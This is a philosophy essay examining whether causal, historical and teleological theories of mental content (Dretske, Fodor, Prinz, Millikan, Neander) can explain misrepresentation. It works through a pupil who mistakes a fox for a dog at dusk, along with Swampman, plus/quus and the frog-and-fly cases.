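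So the dilemma fails in its original form, because a fox can cause Rs now even if it wouldn't have caused them in a lesson. But Dretske still hasn't explained how R can be false. He has shown how R could mean dog during the lessons, but he needs a further reason to think it means dog in the garden at dusk. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation from the same year as Fodor's chapter, Slater also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible under the laws that govern the learner.

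### When the lessons end

Fodor supposes that a whistle marks the end of learning only for the sake of argument, since he doubts that learning has any principled end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that learning a symbol and using it are mixed together. In one afternoon, a child might guess that "dog" covers the neighbour's goat, drop the guess, and confidently call a terrier a dog.

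This matters because whether an R is true can then depend only on when it occurs. Suppose a fox actually crosses the garden and causes an R. If this happens ten minutes before training ends, the fox is one of the causes that fix R's content, and the R is true. If it happens ten minutes after training ends, the R is false, even if the fox, the light and the pupil are exactly the same.

If it is unclear whether the fox appeared before or after training ended, it is unclear whether R means dog or dog-or-fox. Then it is also unclear whether an R caused by a fox is a mistake, even if it occurs thirty years later, when nobody would say the pupil was still in training. So pointing out that other useful distinctions also have unclear boundaries doesn't help much.

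Fodor allows that some idealisation might help, but doubts that it would be enough. Saying that training ends when the pupil's responses settle down doesn't solve the problem, because they could settle down with foxes among the things she responds to. Saying that it ends when the corrections stop doesn't work for people who never stop getting corrections, or for learners who have nobody to correct them.

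Dretske's appeal to good light gives him a better reply. If what matters is the strength of the signal, he doesn't need a date that separates learning from use. A fox in the dark on the Thursday is as irrelevant as a fox in the dark the following month. He could also allow that clear views of dogs go on shaping R for years. But he would have to describe training in terms of conditions instead of a period, and his account would then depend entirely on carrying content over from good conditions to bad ones.

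Fodor also objects that tying error to training would make mental representation basically different from natural representation, since tree rings and smoke are never trained. He considers this a problem for Dretske, who starts with natural signs and builds up from them. It is less of a problem for Fodor, who by the end of the essay has given up on a general theory that would include tree rings and says he is fine with that.

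### What the teacher would have said

Fodor thinks of one more reply on Dretske's behalf. If a fox had caused an R during training, the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but she would not have corrected an R that a dog caused. So dogs and foxes do differ counterfactually after all, and R means dog because of what the teacher would have said.

Fodor thinks neither he nor Dretske can accept this proposal. Dretske's basic principle is that correlations between a symbol and the world determine the symbol's content, but on this proposal the teacher's intention to reward Rs only for dogs determines it. Fodor, like anyone else who wants a naturalistic theory, cannot accept it because an intention already has a content. The pupil's R would mean dog because her teacher intends her to use it for dogs, and the teacher's intention is about dogs because the teacher has a representation that means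 dog. The theory must then explain how the teacher got that representation. If she got it from her own teacher, the same question arises again, and so on back to somebody who had no teacher.

One might keep the corrections and drop the intentions. A correction is a physical event, such as a frown or the sound "no", so one could say that R's content excludes anything that would have led to a frown if it had caused an R. Fodor doesn't discuss this version, which is better than the one he rejects because it doesn't mention what anybody intends.

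But the teacher can make mistakes too. Looking out of the same window on the Thursday evening, she might well have taken the fox for a dog and not frowned. If her frowns depend on whether her own representation of dogs occurs, they separate dogs from foxes only as well as that representation does, and at dusk it doesn't separate them. Saying that she *ought* to have frowned amounts to saying that she made a mistake, and the theory was supposed to explain what a mistake is. One could give her binoculars, or ask what she would have said at noon, but then her corrections in good conditions determine what R means in bad ones, and Dretske again needs a reason for carrying the content over.

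The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the teacher's intentions may have played a part from the start. Readers easily take the lessons to be about dogs because they imagine a teacher who means them to be. Dretske's wording encourages this, since he says the signals must be strong enough to deliver the *required* information, which raises the question of who requires it. The light at dusk is too weak if the lessons are about dogs, but it is adequate if they are about four-legged animals, in which case a fox is as good an example as a spaniel.

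Dretske can try to avoid this by ignoring what anybody requires and asking what information the pupil received under the actual conditions of the lessons, which were held at noon with the animals close by. But he still has to choose which features to hold fixed. If he holds the light fixed and lets the animals vary, R means dog. If he lets the light vary too, R means dog-or-fox. If he holds both fixed, R might just as well mean dog with a collar, since every dog the pupil met had one.

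## The view that only actual causes count

On the actual-history view, only causes that actually occurred help determine what R means. This view avoids Dretske's choice about which features of the lessons to hold fixed, which he has to make because he also counts possible lessons. Dogs caused every R that the pupil produced in her lessons. No fox played a part in forming R, so on this view R's content does not include foxes. The view therefore rejects the fourth premise of Fodor's 1984 argument, that R's content depends partly on what would have caused it.

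### Foxes that took no part

The view fits the way people treat photographs and animal tracks. People take a photograph of Judy to be of her, not of Judy-or-Trudy, even though her twin Trudy could have sat for it. They take tracks to be those of the tiger that left them, even though another tiger could have left them. Similarly, the name "Judy" refers to the twin who was given it, even though her parents might have given it to the other. A defender of the actual-history view can fairly ask why counterfactuals should matter to thoughts when they don't matter to photographs, tracks or names.

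The view also gives a simple answer about the planet with two liquids. The learner there met only XYZ, so her concept is of XYZ. How far away the H2O is doesn't matter, though it did for Dretske.

The view also avoids a suspicion of circularity. *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content* (Artiga 2014) asks why trees would still cause a person's concept of a tree if things had been slightly different. A plausible explanation is that the concept means tree, but then it would be circular to explain the meaning by the counterfactual. Artiga thinks this objection probably applies to every naturalistic theory that relies on counterfactuals, including Fodor's. That seems too strong, since the counterfactual about the fox at dusk doesn't depend on what R means. Still, a view that uses no counterfactuals doesn't have to answer the objection.

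Unlike a photograph, which is of the particular person who sat for it, R has to be true of dogs that the pupil has never met. The actual-history view therefore has to explain how lessons with particular dogs can make R about dogs in general, and the obvious way is through the dogs' properties. Rupert's *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, for example, assumes that the content of a symbol "is a function of past causal interactions" between its tokenings and instances of properties in the subject's surroundings. A spaniel is an instance of the property dog, so if R's past interactions were with instances of that property, R can be about all dogs. But the same spaniel is also an instance of the properties animal, pet and dog-or-fox.

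### Prinz's two conditions

Jesse Prinz gives the actual past a large part in his theory of content, which he set out in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). As Artiga explains, Prinz took ideas from Dretske's learning period, from Fodor, and from Saul Kripke's account of names, on which the origin of a name helps to settle what it refers to. For Prinz, a concept C has X as its content if and only if it meets two conditions:

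1. An X was the incipient cause of C, meaning the first thing to cause C and so to bring the concept into existence.
2. Xs covary lawfully with C, meaning that Xs cause tokens of C in all close possible worlds where the person has C.

A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and it is close if it differs only slightly from the way things are. So the second condition is about counterfactuals, and Prinz doesn't hold the pure actual-history view. But under his first condition, the actual past can rule out a candidate. Foxes at dusk are not part of R's content, however reliably they would have caused Rs, because a dog caused the first R.

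Suppose that a child's concept of water began with some water in a blue cup. Prinz's conditions then sort the candidates as follows.

| Candidate content | First cause? | Lawful covariation? | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XYZ | No | Yes, if close worlds contain XYZ | No |
| Whatever is in the blue cup | Yes | No, since milk in the cup would not cause the concept | No |
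| H2O-or-XYZ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With only the covariation condition, the child's concept would refer to XYZ as well as H2O, because XYZ would cause the concept in a world where it filled the lakes. The first-cause condition excludes XYZ. Covariation is still needed to exclude incidental features of the first drink, such as its being in a blue cup. Together, the two conditions imply that the concept refers only to H2O, which is the result most philosophers want.

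The last row is a problem because the first drink was H2O, and anything that is H2O is also H2O-or-XYZ. Artiga points out that a theorist who admits disjunctive causes will struggle to exclude this one, and being H2O or a unicorn would also count as a cause.

### Twenty dogs

The same thing happens to R even if every cause counts, not only the first. Suppose the pupil's lessons consist of twenty presentations of dogs, each of which causes an R. The content dog fits all twenty. So does dog-or-fox, because every dog is a dog-or-fox, and so do animal and dog-looking thing.

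Real lessons also include things that aren't dogs. Suppose the teacher next shows the pupil four cats, three goats and three furry cushions. The pupil applies R to each one, and the teacher says no every time. The teacher then corrects her for applying R to a fox in good light, and finally to a papier-mâché dog. A reading of R fits a corrected case if it excludes the thing shown.

| Reading of R | 20 dogs | 10 corrected cats, goats and cushions added | Corrected fox added | Corrected papier-mâché dog added |
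|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20/20 | 30/30 | 31/31 | 32/32 |
| Dog-or-fox | 20/20 | 30/30 | 30/31 | 31/32 |
| Animal | 20/20 | 23/30 | 23/31 | 24/32 |
| Dog-looking thing | 20/20 | 30/30 | 31/31 | 31/32 |
| Dog-or-wolf | 20/20 | 30/30 | 31/31 | 32/32 |

The teacher's corrections rule out some readings. The cats and goats are enough to eliminate *animal*, but she has to show a fox to eliminate *dog-or-fox* and a good fake to eliminate *dog-looking thing*. *Dog-or-wolf* is never eliminated, because she never shows a wolf. If ten kinds of thing never appear in the lessons, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, readings that combine *dog* with some selection of those ten (including the empty selection, which is just *dog*), and all of them fit the lessons perfectly. Showing one more kind and correcting the pupil about it halves the number. But there are far more than ten kinds of thing in the world, and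 the teacher would have to show all of them to leave only *dog*.

Some readings are too narrow rather than too wide. If the twenty dogs were eight spaniels, seven terriers and five labradors, then "spaniel, terrier or labrador" also fits all 32 cases. On that reading, the pupil is wrong to call her first poodle a dog.

The actual-history view improves on Dretske's position in one respect. When only the twenty dogs count, dog and dog-or-fox correlate with R equally well, so Fodor's principle of charity no longer favours the disjunction. But the R at dusk is false only if something favours dog over dog-or-fox, and equal correlation doesn't.

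The teacher's corrections raise a further difficulty for a strict version of the view. When the pupil applies R to a cat, the cat actually causes that use of R. If every actual cause contributed to the content, R would mean at least dog-or-cat, so the teacher's "no" has to cancel the cat's contribution. This requires no appeal to counterfactuals, since the teacher actually said "no", but it makes R's content depend on what followed each use of R as well as on what caused it.

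### Causing R by being a dog

A defender might reply that the spaniel caused an R by being a dog, not by being a dog-or-fox. Some philosophers would support this by excluding disjunctive properties as unnatural, but that wouldn't rule out every rival. Artiga uses the example of a man, John, whose concept seems to be of monarch butterflies. If the concept's first cause was a monarch, it was also a butterfly and an insect, and none of these properties is disjunctive.

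In an earlier version of his theory, published in 2000, Prinz required that Xs cause the concept in virtue of being Xs. He explained "in virtue of" partly by saying that the thing would not have caused the concept if it had not been an X. Applying this to the spaniel means asking what it would have caused if it hadn't been a dog. It would not have caused an R if it had been a goat, but it would have if it had been a fox and the light had been poor. The defender therefore relies again on the counterfactuals that the actual-history view was supposed to avoid.

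Leaving "in virtue of" unexplained isn't a good option either. Artiga remarks that if a theorist could use the phrase without explaining it, there would be no need for first causes or covariation. The theorist could just say that a concept means whatever causes it in virtue of being that thing, which is hardly more informative than saying that the concept means what it means.

By 2002 Prinz had another device, which he called semantic markers. To find out whether John's concept is of a kind or of an appearance, one asks whether monarchs would still cause it if they looked different. If they would, it is a concept of a kind, and if not, it is a concept of monarch-looking things. Artiga objects that this doesn't distinguish a concept of monarchs from one of butterflies or insects, since all of these are kinds.

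He then tries to repair the theory on Prinz's behalf. Whenever two properties X and Y both meet Prinz's conditions, one is to look at the closest worlds where some Xs are not Ys. If those Xs still cause the concept, it represents X and not Y. If they don't, it doesn't represent X. Applied to R, the test goes badly for dog:

1. Let X be dog-or-fox and Y be dog. Both meet Prinz's conditions.
2. The dog-or-foxes that aren't dogs are foxes.
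3. In some close worlds a fox crosses the garden at dusk and causes an R.
4. So by this test R represents dog-or-fox and not dog.

Swapping the two properties doesn't help, because no world contains a dog that isn't a dog-or-fox. There may also be close worlds where foxes appear only in good light and cause no Rs, so the test may give no single answer. Artiga rejects the repair because people also make mistakes in other possible worlds, where John would still take other butterflies and toys for monarchs. A theory that considers only the first actual cause can treat later causes as errors. If it also uses other worlds to choose among the properties of that first cause, it must distinguish errors in those worlds from correct uses.

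### Plus and quus

Kripke made a well-known argument about finite histories in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes as a sceptical argument against a certain conception of meaning. Kripke defines a function, quus, that gives the sum of two numbers if both are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, supposes that she has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic then asks why she is so sure that 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5, since she may have meant quus by "+" all along.

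Her past sums can't settle whether she means plus or quus. If she has worked through every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, she has done 3,249 sums, and both functions give the same answer to all of them. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function he was supposed to be following.

This part of the argument also applies to R, because a finite record fits many functions or properties, and these can differ on the next case. More sums of the same sort wouldn't help, because the sceptic could replace 57 with a higher number. Similarly, after the pupil is corrected about foxes, someone could raise the same doubt about wolves.

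The rest of Kripke's argument is harder to apply here. His sceptic also denies that a person's dispositions, meaning what she would answer if asked, can settle what she means by "+". A critic of the actual-history view doesn't need that step, because the view already excludes the pupil's dispositions. The critic also draws a much weaker conclusion, that the causes which actually occurred don't determine what R means, which leaves open whether something else does.

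Another difference is that dogs, unlike numbers, cause things. A causal theorist can say that the animals' being dogs made a difference to the pupil's Rs, but nobody can say that the function plus made a difference to someone's sums. So the theorist has a possible answer that Kripke's sceptic doesn't have to consider. But this answer is the reply that the animals caused R in virtue of being dogs, and the theorist still has to explain that without asking what a fox would have done.

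### Laws without counterfactuals

Dretske's account was about information, which requires a lawful connection, and it isn't obvious that the actual-history view still requires one. Suppose a broken fuel gauge is stuck at half, and by luck the tank has been half full on each of the last twenty mornings. The gauge's reading was correct every morning, but it carried no information about how much petrol was in the tank.

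The actual-history view can explain what is wrong here, because the petrol didn't cause the readings. It can deal with Dretske's two rooms at 72°F in the same way, since only one of them warmed the thermometer. So the theory can give up counterfactuals about foxes and still distinguish causes from coincidences.

A defender of the actual-history view can accept that causation itself involves counterfactuals, though one might raise this as an objection. Rupert mentions the option, which he associates with David Lewis, of understanding causation as counterfactual dependence. Roughly, this spaniel caused this R because the R would not have occurred if the spaniel hadn't been there. This counterfactual removes a cause that really occurred, whereas Fodor's adds one that never did, and the defender can consistently accept the first kind while ignoring the second.

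Collars are a harder problem, because if all twenty dogs wore them, dog-with-a-collar fits every lesson. A law could exclude the collars by also covering dogs without them. But if the lessons included no dog without a collar, such a dog is an unpresented stimulus, like the fox. A defender who admits the dog without a collar but excludes the fox needs a reason, and it can't be that one of them is a dog, since that assumes R is about dogs.

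The view excludes the fox by considering only what actually happened. It therefore loses what made laws attractive, which was that they extend R to dogs the pupil never met. This seems to me its most serious drawback. The view is still a causal theory, but no longer a theory of lawful information in Dretske's sense.

Prinz keeps a law in his theory, but it doesn't help with this. His covariation condition asks whether Xs would cause the concept and ignores whatever else would. Dogs with collars would go on causing Rs, so they pass. (Fodor later added a requirement about actual causes to a theory that also compares one law with another, which is a different combination.)

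### A duplicate with no past

Suppose that on the evening of the last lesson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of the pupil. Philosophers call such a creature Swampman, after an example Donald Davidson published in 1987. When a terrier walks past, the same neurons fire in the pupil and in her duplicate, but no dog has affected the duplicate before. It has no record of past presentations, so nothing in its history favors dog over teapot as the content of R. If only past causes give R its content, the duplicate's R had no content when the duplicate came into existence.

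Many people find this hard to believe, since the duplicate would pat the terrier and say "good dog". Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, explains that Prinz introduced the covariation condition partly to deal with this case. The duplicate would respond to dogs just as the pupil would, so the counterfactuals are the same for both. But Prinz's other condition requires a first cause, and the duplicate's R hasn't had one. Artiga concludes that the first-cause condition rules out the contents that the covariation condition was meant to supply.

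Philosophers who tie content to history have replied that intuitions about a creature like this shouldn't decide the matter. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) sets out their positive argument, which applies to theories based on biological functions. The argument is that content requires standards of correctness, and nothing in a newly formed accidental creature is subject to such standards, so it has no contents. He illustrates the second premise by imagining that lightning creates a copy of him during a heart attack. Something would be wrong with him but not with the copy, because nothing in the copy's past makes pumping blood the function of the lump in its chest.

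Defenders of the actual-history view can also appeal to the comparison with photographs. A chemical stain that happened to look exactly like the photograph of Judy wouldn't be a photograph of her. The duplicate is a harder case, because its inner states guide it around the furniture and towards the terrier. Still, someone already convinced that history matters to content will probably accept the result.

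Lalor himself wants a compromise, in which the copy needs some contact with particular surroundings before its states are about anything. He imagines that a fly is annoying him when the lightning strikes, and that he and his copy begin to raise a hand in the same way. If there is also a fly near the copy, the copy goes on waving, follows the fly with its eyes and mutters about it, and Lalor thinks that by then its states are about the fly. On his view, if someone moved the copy from planet to planet between instants, so that it never completed a single act of perception, its states would be about nothing.

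This suits the idea of a first cause quite well. The duplicate's R could get its content from the terrier, a few moments after the lightning. But if a fox at dusk triggered R before the terrier did, R would mean fox, and the duplicate would mistake every dog it later met for a fox.

### Bad first causes

People with ordinary histories can face the same problem. Suppose the first of the pupil's twenty presentations was a fox in poor light and the other nineteen were dogs. Prinz's first-cause condition rules out dog, because the first presentation wasn't a dog. Fox remains a candidate if foxes would go on causing Rs in close worlds. In that case, all nineteen of the pupil's later Rs are mistakes. Counting the whole history also gives a bad result, because dog fits only nineteen of the twenty cases and dog-or-fox fits them all.

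Artiga has a similar example of someone whose concept was first caused by a caiman and who has used it for crocodiles ever since. Prinz's theory implies that this person has been misapplying a concept of caimans all his life, though it is more natural to say that he has a concept of crocodiles. According to Artiga, David Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, considers it too strong to require that a concept's content be its first cause. If a certain kind of thing systematically causes the concept, the concept can plausibly come to represent that kind, whatever first caused it. This objection is convincing, because many children must first encounter butterflies as puppets or dogs as soft toys, and they aren't mistaken when they later apply those concepts to real butterflies and dogs.

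Prinz replies that at some point a new concept replaces the old one, and that the new concept's first cause is a crocodile. Artiga answers with a dilemma. If the first crocodile already starts a new concept, then every new kind of cause does the same, and nobody ever misapplies a concept. If the new concept starts later, a particular crocodile has to start it. In Artiga's later version of the example, the man might be wrong about the 55th crocodile and right about the 56th, although nothing noticeable changed between them.

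The exact number may matter less than Artiga suggests. The new concept means the same whichever crocodile starts it, since they are all crocodiles. Prinz could leave it vague which one it was, but he would still need grounds for saying that there is a new concept. The neurons may be the same as before, and the man never decided to start a new concept. Prinz can't use the change in content as grounds, because first causes are supposed to explain the concept's content.

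Prinz's theory also has difficulty with concepts that cover two things from the start. Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade. Someone might always have applied one concept to both, without deferring to experts about which of them counts. If the first piece he saw was jadeite, then on Prinz's theory his concept means jadeite, and he is wrong about every piece of nephrite. Artiga finds this implausible, and it is odd for the concept's meaning to depend on which stone he happened to see first. Prinz could say that the first cause was jadeite-or-nephrite, but then he would have to explain why the first cause of the child's concept of water wasn't H2O-or-XYZ.

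Prinz also considers accepting that origins fix content permanently. He compares a concept to a tool. A fly swatter is still a fly swatter even if its maker only ever uses it as a paperweight. Artiga replies that it is a fly swatter because its maker intended it to be one, and a naturalistic theory can't explain the contents of concepts by appealing to intentions. He adds that the tool can also be a paperweight, whereas Prinz's theory doesn't let the old concept be about crocodiles too.

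Prinz's comparison would be more helpful if a concept could have a function without anyone having intended it to. Hearts seem to be like this, since they are for pumping blood although no person designed them. But they have that function because of what earlier hearts did, not because of what caused the first heart. If R has a function in the same sense, the dogs in the pupil's lessons matter because of what R did once they had caused it.

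## The view that an acquired function selects the content

Things with functions can fail to perform them. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, because its function is to indicate how much petrol there is. Dretske used this example in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". As Slater explains, Dretske distinguishes what the needle's position naturally means from what it means because of the needle's function. When the tank is empty, a "full" reading doesn't naturally mean that the tank is full, but that is still its functional meaning, so the reading is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, all teleological theories share this strategy of explaining correct and incorrect representation by the norms that come with functions.

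A function can also select one of the several things a state depends on. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so people could use the same tube to measure either. Likewise, if R has the function of indicating dogs, then R means dog, and an R caused by a fox at dusk is false.

But people gave the gauge and the thermometer their functions, and a naturalistic theory can't rely on anyone's intentions. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that learning can give an inner state a function without anyone intending it.

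### How learning gives a state its function

Dretske distinguishes two ways of explaining behaviour. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates them with a garage door that opens on a warm day. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This triggering explanation doesn't explain why anyone wired the thermostat to the garage door rather than the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. That would be a structuring explanation, and Dretske thinks that what a state indicates can figure in structuring explanations.

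His main example is a rat that learns to press a lever when a lamp is on.

1. The lamp comes on, and a state C occurs in the rat's brain. C indicates that the lamp is on, since C would not have occurred if the lamp had been off. At this stage C has no effect on the rat's paw.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the lamp is on, and food arrives. Pressing the lever in the dark brings nothing.
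3. After enough repetitions, C begins to cause the pressing movement, M.
4. C came to cause M because it indicates that the lamp is on. A state with no connection to the lamp would not have gained control of the paw in this way.
5. C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the lamp is on, and so it represents the lamp as being on.
6. If an electrode later causes C in the dark, C still represents the lamp as being on, and it is false.

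Dretske regards C as at least a simple belief because C now guides what the rat does. He takes from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer.

Lockery and Stich find that this account fits the biology of learning quite well. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, and withdraws it more strongly after a shock to the tail. When experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with tail shocks, the slug's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not. Each neuron indicates a touch on a particular part of the siphon, so what a neuron indicates helps explain which connection the learning strengthens.

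Indication isn't always enough for learning, however. Slater describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla in which two groups of rats received a shock every time they heard a certain tone, so the tone was a perfect sign of shock for both. One group also received shocks without the tone, and only the other group learned to react to the tone. A structuring explanation therefore has to mention how often the shock, or the food, comes without the sign as well as with it.

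Unlike his 1981 training proposal, Dretske's account gives him a reason to say that R means the same at dusk as at noon. If R acquired at noon the function of indicating dogs, it can keep that function at dusk, just as an eye in a dark room keeps the function of seeing.

### Dog and not dog-or-fox

To apply this to the pupil without relying on a teacher's intentions, suppose the dogs themselves provide the reward. The pupil happens to hold out her hand to a dog, and it licks her fingers, which she enjoys. After several dogs have done this, R begins to make her hold out her hand. A fox at dusk would also have caused an R, but a wild fox would have run away instead of licking her fingers.

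Dretske can say that R gained control of her hand because it indicated dogs, not because it indicated dogs-or-foxes. Explanations often distinguish between true descriptions of the same event. If a brick breaks a window, it is true that a brick-or-feather hit the window, but the window broke because a brick hit it. Mentioning feathers makes the explanation worse, since a feather would not have broken the glass. Mentioning foxes likewise makes the explanation of the pupil's learning worse, since a fox would not have licked her hand.

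So the "because" in Dretske's account still depends on a counterfactual about foxes, but a different one from Fodor's. Fodor asks whether a fox would have caused an R. Dretske can agree that it would have, and ask whether this would have helped R gain control of her hand. It would have hindered R, because she would have held out her hand for nothing. This gives Dretske a reason to exclude the fox that the actual-history view lacked.

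Dretske's reason for excluding foxes works only for foxes that run away. A tame fox that came up at dusk and licked her fingers would have caused an R and rewarded her, just as a dog would. A hammer would have broken the window too, so by the same test "a brick-or-hammer hit it" explains the break at least as well as "a brick hit it". Dretske could reply that no tame fox actually took part in the learning, but no wild fox did either, and he excluded wild foxes because of what they would have done.

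A bad-tempered dog that would have bitten the pupil raises the opposite difficulty. It would not have helped R gain control of her hand, so the test seems to exclude it from R's content. The test sorts animals by what they would have done to her hand, which differs from sorting them by whether they are dogs.

### Monarchs and viceroys

Lockery and Stich raise a similar difficulty using one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that has eaten one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't have the substance. Suppose a bird has eaten several foul monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one monarch that tasted fine. It now avoids all such butterflies, because they all cause the same state, C.

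According to Dretske, C indicates many things but represents only the one that explains why C causes the bird's behaviour. Only the foul monarchs punished the bird, so Lockery and Stich conclude that on his account C represents foul monarchs. They think this is the wrong result, and to support this they describe a rat that gets food for only some of its presses while the lamp is on. By the same reasoning, the rat's C would represent only the flashes that go with food. But the rat learns about the lamp, which explains why it keeps pressing when no food comes.

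They consider the alternative that C represents everything it can't tell apart. The rat's C then represents every flash of the lamp, as it should, but the bird's C represents both monarchs and viceroys, so the bird is never wrong about a viceroy. In general, nothing that causes C can make it false.

The objection about foul monarchs depends on a loose notion of indication, in which C indicates whatever it strongly correlates with. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, uses a stricter one, in which C indicates something only if C would not have occurred without it. A monarch that tastes fine also causes C, so C never indicated foul monarchs in this sense and can't have acquired the function of indicating them. Similarly, R never indicated good-tempered dogs, because a bad-tempered one would have caused an R just as easily. Dretske can therefore reject contents that are too narrow.

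The stricter notion creates another problem for him. If viceroys are common, C doesn't indicate monarchs either; it can at most indicate monarch-or-viceroy. The pupil's case raises the question of whether R indicated dogs during her lessons, given that a fox at dusk would also have caused it.

### Whether R ever indicated dogs

Slater points out that Dretske's 1986 paper requires a weaker connection for natural signs than the strictly lawful one he required in 1981. A ringing doorbell is a sign that someone is at the door as long as the squirrels in the neighbourhood don't press doorbells, even though no law of nature stops them. If doorbells were made of nuts and squirrels started pressing them, the ringing would no longer be a sign of visitors. In his 1988 book, Dretske says that the inner signs animals rely on often have only "local validity", in the animal's natural habitat or somewhere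 like it.

This lets him answer Fodor without denying that a fox would have caused an R. If no foxes lived in the region during the lessons, R indicated dogs there in the way the bell indicates visitors. Suppose foxes move into the region a year later. R then becomes a less reliable sign of dogs, but it has already acquired its function, so the Rs that foxes cause are false.

The answer is less satisfactory if there were foxes in the wood behind the garden that happened not to come out during the lessons. Stich imagines a species of bird that lives all across a state. Monarchs and viceroys are both common at one end, and viceroys become steadily rarer toward the other end, where there are only monarchs. He sees no principled way to say where C stops indicating monarch-or-viceroy and starts indicating monarch. When a bird in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, it is unclear whether the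 bird has made a mistake.

A theory could perhaps tolerate this vague boundary if it gave clear answers at both ends of the state. Slater's version is more worrying. She imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to press doorbells. As he releases more of them, the ringing becomes a worse sign that a person is at the door. Slater thinks the point at which it stops being a sign depends on what the householder wants and believes. Someone desperate for a visit from a cosmetics seller might tolerate many false alarms. If Slater is right, indication presupposes wants and beliefs, and Dretske can't use it to explain where beliefs get their contents.

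The table gives the results for R, depending on where the foxes were and which conditions count.

| Foxes during the lessons | Conditions that count | What R indicated | R at a fox at dusk, years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the region | Any light | Dog | False |
| Rare in the region | Any light | Unclear | Unclear |
| Common nearby, but the pupil met none | Any light | Dog-or-fox | True |
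| Common nearby, but the pupil met none | Noon, a few feet away | Dog | False |

The third row is odd because the foxes in the wood had no effect on the lessons. R would have gained control of the pupil's hand in the same way if those foxes had never existed, yet they affect what R indicated, and so the function that R could acquire. Dretske could avoid this by counting only the animals that affected her learning, but he would then return to the actual-history view and its many equally good contents. Godfrey-Smith, in *Indication and adaptation* (1992), also concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

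Dretske does better with the last row, which brings back the appeal to good light. He now has a reason for choosing those conditions, because R gained control of the pupil's hand in them. The account also handles collars. Even if every dog in the neighbourhood wore one, so that R indicated collared dogs, the collars had nothing to do with the licking and don't help explain why R took control. This seems to be the best version of Dretske's view, although it still can't exclude a tame look-alike that would have deceived the pupil at noon.

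### The frog and the fly

Fodor argues that functions are as indeterminate as causes. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet thrown past it, since the pellet is small, dark and moving. Where frogs evolved, most of the small dark things that moved past them were flies. The function of the state that makes a frog snap may therefore be to detect flies, or it may equally be to detect small dark moving things. The frog is wrong about the pellet only if the function is to detect flies. According to Fodor, natural selection doesn't determine which function the state has, because a frog's survival depends on how many flies it eats and not on how anyone describes them.

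Like the fox, the pellet is a stimulus that was never presented. The ponds where frogs evolved had no lead pellets, but a pellet there would have made a frog snap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of rabbits that freeze when they see a dog or anything that looks like one. It credits Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander with the reply that being a dog, rather than looking like one, explains why freezing helped, since things that merely look like dogs don't eat rabbits. Likewise, snapping helped frogs because flies are nourishing. Snapping at small, dark flies would have done no good if they had been indigestible.

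Millikan's version of the reply distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the part of the system (or the other animal) that responds to it. David Papineau explains this in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. On this approach, other possible causes of the leopard call, such as a leopard-shaped bush, don't affect its content, because running into the trees doesn't help when there is only a bush.

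The reply excludes lead pellets, but it doesn't give the frog a content about flies in particular. Suppose there is an edible beetle that no frog has ever met. It would have made a frog snap and would have fed it just as well as a fly, so the frogs seem to have succeeded because flies are food. Nicholas Agar made a similar objection about the rabbits. He thought the best explanation of their success mentions predators with certain characteristics, not dogs as such. The pupil's R would then mean something like "animal that licks hands", and a tame fox would make it true.

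Neander thinks that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. She agrees that explanations by natural selection can discriminate between properties that always went together. But the frog's visual system helps to feed the frog by responding to small dark moving things, and when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, nothing in that system has malfunctioned. Neander and Millikan both appeal to what explains the frog's success, but they disagree about whether the frog misrepresents the pellet, because Neander is explaining how the detector works as part of that system and Millikan is explaining why the snapping was worthwhile. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same indeterminacy in neurons that fire when a dragonfly sees a mosquito.

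Although Dretske's 1988 account concerns what individuals learn, Stich finds the same indeterminacy in the rat. He supposes that the experimenter closes a switch, which turns on the lamp and closes another switch that connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's C then indicates that the lamp is on, that both switches are closed, that the city has electricity, and that pressing the lever will bring food. Stich is sure that C doesn't have the function of indicating the state of the power supply, but he can't see why its function should be to indicate that the lamp is on rather than that pressing the lever will bring food. Dretske gives no analysis of functions that would settle this and relies on the reader's intuitive grasp of them.

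Stich adds a case from outside the laboratory. When Fido's owner, Clyde, is drunk, he fumbles with the lock and beats Fido. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that makes him hide might have the function of indicating that there is a certain sound, that Clyde is drunk, or that Fido will be beaten unless he hides.

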